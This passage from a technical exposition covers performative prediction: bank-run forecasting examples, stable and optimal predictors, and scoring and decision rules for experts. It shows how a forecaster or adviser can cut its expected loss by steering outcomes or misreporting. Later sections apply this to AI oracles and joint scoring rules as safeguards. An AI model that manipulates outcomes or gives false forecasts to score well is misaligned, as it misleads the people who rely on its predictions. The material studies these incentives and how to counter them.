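which is lowest at p = 0. As before, this loss is the sum of the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, and a part, g(1 − g), that measures how unpredictable the event is.

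| Announced p | Probability of a run | Squared gap | Unpredictability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

A forecast of 0 is false, because announcing it makes the probability of a run 0.2. It still scores better than the true forecast because it calms depositors and makes the event easier to predict. A proper scoring rule guarantees that the truth has the lowest expected loss only when the probability is fixed, and here the probability changes with the forecast. The logarithmic rule rules out announcing 0, which would have an infinite expected loss, but the best announcement is then about 0.18, which is still false because it makes the probability of a run 0.29.

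### Self-consistent forecasts

A forecast p is self-consistent if it is still true after it is announced, so that g(p) = p. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern in 1954 by showing that such a forecast exists if g is continuous. The graph of a continuous g runs without a break from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where g(p) = p.

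There may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give another example of a bank run, in which

g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, though depositors would much prefer 0.1. The forecaster can reduce her expected loss to 0.054 by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6 per cent likely.

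If the response to a forecast jumps, there may be no self-consistent forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the event is certain to happen if the forecast is below 0.5 and certain not to happen otherwise. Such jumps are common where people act on a threshold, as when a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cut-off.

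Randomising helps here, as it did with calibration on arbitrary sequences. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, considers an event whose probability is p + 0.01 when the forecast p is 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 when p is higher, so no single forecast matches the probability it produces. But a forecaster can toss a coin each day to choose between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it. Her errors are then +0.01 and −0.01 equally often, so they nearly cancel in any test that treats almost equal forecasts almost alike.

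Perdomo proves that something similar is always possible. Some methods for arbitrary sequences guarantee calibration, in this sense, against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. People who react to forecasts can't cause larger errors than such an opponent could, so the forecaster runs one of these methods for n rounds and then, as with omnipredictors, picks one of the resulting predictors at random. Its errors are nearly uncorrelated with every test in a chosen class, and the remaining correlation shrinks like 1/√n, however abruptly people respond.

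So public forecasts can be reliable, at least in this sense, though Morgenstern thought they couldn't. But reliability is less valuable when forecasts affect outcomes. In Perdomo's example, the calibrated forecaster has a Brier loss of about 0.25, the worst possible there. Someone who always announced 0, or always announced 1, would have a loss of 0.01.

### Stable predictors and predictors with the lowest loss

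Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards that coincide when forecasts don't influence outcomes. A predictor is performatively stable if, once it is in use, no other predictor in its class would have a lower expected loss on the resulting outcomes. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss in its class when each predictor is judged on the outcomes that its own use would produce. For the newspaper, 0.4 is stable and 0 is optimal.

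The optimal predictor sometimes exaggerates to make outcomes more certain. In one of their examples, a feature x is 1 or −1 with equal chances, and the predictor forecasts 0.5 + θx for some number θ. Suppose the event then has probability 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx. The stable predictor has θ = 0.25. When x is 1, it forecasts 0.75, which matches the event's probability. The optimal predictor has θ = 1/3 and forecasts 0.83 when the probability is 0.77. Its exaggerated forecasts move the event's probability closer to 0 or 1, which lowers the expected Brier loss from 0.188 to 0.183.

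Forecasters often reach a stable predictor unintentionally, by refitting their models whenever new data arrive. If the newspaper starts at 0 and always announces the latest frequency of runs, its forecasts are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, halving the distance to 0.4 each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable predictor if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data respond weakly enough to the predictor. For the Brier loss of a single forecast, "weakly enough" means that the slope of g stays below 1. In their example with the jump, which has no stable predictor, retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever and are always wrong.

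They also show that the stable and optimal predictors must be close together if the response is weak. When the response is stronger, they can be as far apart as possible. Suppose the probability of a run is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the forecast. Retraining leads to the only stable forecast, 0.5, whose expected Brier loss of 0.25 is the highest of any forecast. Announcing either 0 or 1 gives an expected loss of 0.1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that there are examples like this with an arbitrarily large gap in loss.

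Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the effect of switching predictors into learning and steering. Suppose the newspaper switches its forecast from 0.4 to 0. Learning is the change in loss on the outcomes that followed from the old forecast, and here it raises the loss from 0.24 to 0.40. Steering is the change in loss that comes from the new forecast altering the outcomes, and it lowers the loss from 0.40 to 0.20. A predictor can therefore reduce its loss by changing people's behaviour rather than by predicting it more accurately.

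Stability is also much easier to verify than optimality. To verify that a predictor is stable, one collects outcomes while it is in use and checks that no other predictor fits them better. Verifying optimality requires knowing what would have happened under a different predictor, which the same data generally do not show. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives this as one reason to prefer stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a generalised form of stability is achievable with no assumptions about how people respond, but leaves open in which natural settings stable predictors also have low loss.

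### How far a proper rule can push a forecaster

Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a better choice of scoring rule would make the self-consistent forecast the best one. For yes-or-no events, the tangent picture explains why this is so hard. The expected loss of announcing p is the height, at g(p), of the tangent to the curve H drawn at p. If this is lowest at some p strictly between 0 and 1, its derivative there is zero, which gives

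g(p) − p = g′(p) H′(p)/w(p),

where g′ and H′ are slopes and w is the curvature of H. The left side is the forecaster's error. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point, or if H is flat there, which for the Brier loss happens only at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the best forecast has no chance of being self-consistent, unless it is at the edge of the range.

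The formula also gives an upper limit on the error. Under the Brier loss, H′/w is 0.5 − p, which is at most 0.5 in absolute value, so the forecast can't be off by more than half the steepest slope of g. For the newspaper, this limit is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.2.

The error shrinks if the rule's curvature is large everywhere compared with its slope, as it is for an exponential curve. If the slope of H is proportional to −e^(50p), the newspaper's best forecast is 0.42, which makes the probability of a run 0.41. Replacing 50 with a large enough number makes the error as small as one likes. But the rule with 50 penalizes a small error near a probability of 2/3 about 4,000 times as heavily as an equal error near 1/2, so a forecaster would have little reason to be careful near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves such accuracy has stakes that vary exponentially.

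With three or more possible outcomes, this remedy fails. For any proper rule, some responses of a given strength produce an error above a fixed minimum, and for weak responses that minimum is roughly proportional to the strength. In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear responses, the best forecast under the Brier loss was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities. These are toy examples, but they suggest that large errors don't require unusual circumstances.

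An alternative is to change what the forecaster optimises. She can treat the probabilities that followed her last forecast as fixed, choose the best forecast for them, and repeat. This is retraining again, and when it converges, the result is self-consistent. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, the one she reaches depends on where she starts. In the second bank example, a forecaster who starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and one who starts above it ends at 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues think this arbitrariness may improve the safety of AI systems that only answer questions, because such a system isn't selecting the future that is easiest to predict. They also show that prices in a prediction market are close to self-consistent if each trader is small, since no trader can then gain much by moving the outcome.

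### Advice that decides what happens

Forecasts have the most influence when someone uses them to choose an action. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in whichever of solar or wind power has the better forecast. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company never finds out how the option it rejects would have done, so it pays her according to how much she improves the Brier loss of the forecast for the option it chooses.

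If she is honest, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the forecast for wind. If she says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. She then expects to improve the Brier loss of the solar forecast by (2/3 − 1/3)² = 1/9, but the company has taken the worse option.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision maker must take every action with positive probability to give experts a strict incentive to forecast honestly for every action. If the company chose the less promising option one time in twenty, it would multiply the reward for that option's forecast by twenty. Each forecast would then count equally in expectation, whatever the expert said. But the company would sometimes have to make an investment it believed to be worse.

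In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a decision maker who always follows an expert's recommendation. The expert recommends an action, forecasts its outcome, and is paid according to the forecast and what happens. If the payment is based on the Brier loss, he would rather recommend a project that is certain to fail than one with an even chance of success, because he can forecast the failure perfectly. They prove that the decision maker can give him a strict incentive to reveal the best action and its expected value to her, but nothing else about its outcome. Rewarding him for accuracy about other details, such as the variance, would tempt him to recommend actions for which those details are easy to forecast.

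Every rule that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose a share pays 1 if the investment makes a profit and nothing otherwise, and the price rises steadily from zero, so that q shares cost q²/2 in total. An expert who recommends wind buys shares until the price reaches his probability of a profit, 0.4, which reveals that probability. His expected gain is 0.4²/2 = 0.08. Recommending solar would earn him only 0.056, so he recommends wind. He must never be able to bet against the project, because he might then recommend a bad one.

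If he buys q shares and the project pays y, he gains qy − q²/2, which equals half of y² − (q − y)². His gain is therefore y²/2, which depends only on the outcome, minus half the Brier loss. The y²/2 term wouldn't change the best forecast if forecasts had no influence on the outcome, but here it makes success more attractive than predictable failure.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a different remedy for powerful AI systems. Two predictors forecast the result of every action, and each one's reward is the other's loss minus its own. If one of them reports the true probability for each action, the other can't expect to beat it on any action, so it gains nothing by influencing which action is chosen. In the solar example, the expert gained from lying because the existing forecast for solar was wrong.

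*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) points out that a recommendation can be scored in the ordinary way if the relevant outcome doesn't depend on whether anyone follows it. This is true for the fruit grower, because heating an orchard doesn't change whether there is a frost.

### Which comparisons survive

Proper scoring rules, dominance and the statistical tests still work for comparing unpublished forecasts as long as the published forecast stays the same, because the outcomes then have fixed probabilities. But these comparisons can't show which forecaster would do better if published. Suppose the newspaper announces 0 and a rival privately says 0.2, which is exactly right. The rival's expected Brier loss is 0.16, and the newspaper's is 0.20. If the newspaper had printed the rival's forecast, the probability of the event would have risen to 0.3 and the expected loss would have been 0.22.

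One published forecaster can rarely dominate another under every proper rule, because it can do so only if both lead to the event happening with the same frequency. If the frequencies differ, a large enough reward or penalty attached to the event can put either forecaster ahead. For example, subtracting 1 from the Brier loss whenever a run occurs leaves it proper, but changes the expected loss of announcing p from 0.2 + 0.1p to −0.4p, which reverses the ranking of every pair of forecasts. Anyone who ranks published forecasters therefore has to decide how much the outcomes matter, as well as the errors.

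A best predictor can still exist without a choice of loss, but it has to give the probability of the event under each possible action. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, replace p*(x) with p*(x, a), the probability of the event if someone with information x takes action a. For the newspaper, the action is the announcement, and p* is the whole curve 0.2 + 0.5p. Someone who knows the curve can find the best announcement for any purpose. Announcing 0 gives the lowest Brier loss and the fewest runs, announcing 0.4 makes the forecast match the resulting probability, and announcing 1 is best for a speculator who hopes that the bank will fail.

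Kim and Perdomo also show how to learn an omnipredictor for this setting. It works for any finite family of bounded losses, including losses that reward opposite outcomes. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of losses and rules, and the method assumes nothing about how smoothly outcomes respond to actions. The method needs data in which actions were chosen at random, which is feasible for a school testing a tutoring scheme but not for a newspaper forecasting bank runs. It also requires that the action affect only the outcome, not the information x, so it doesn't cover loan applicants who change their applications to suit the bank's model.
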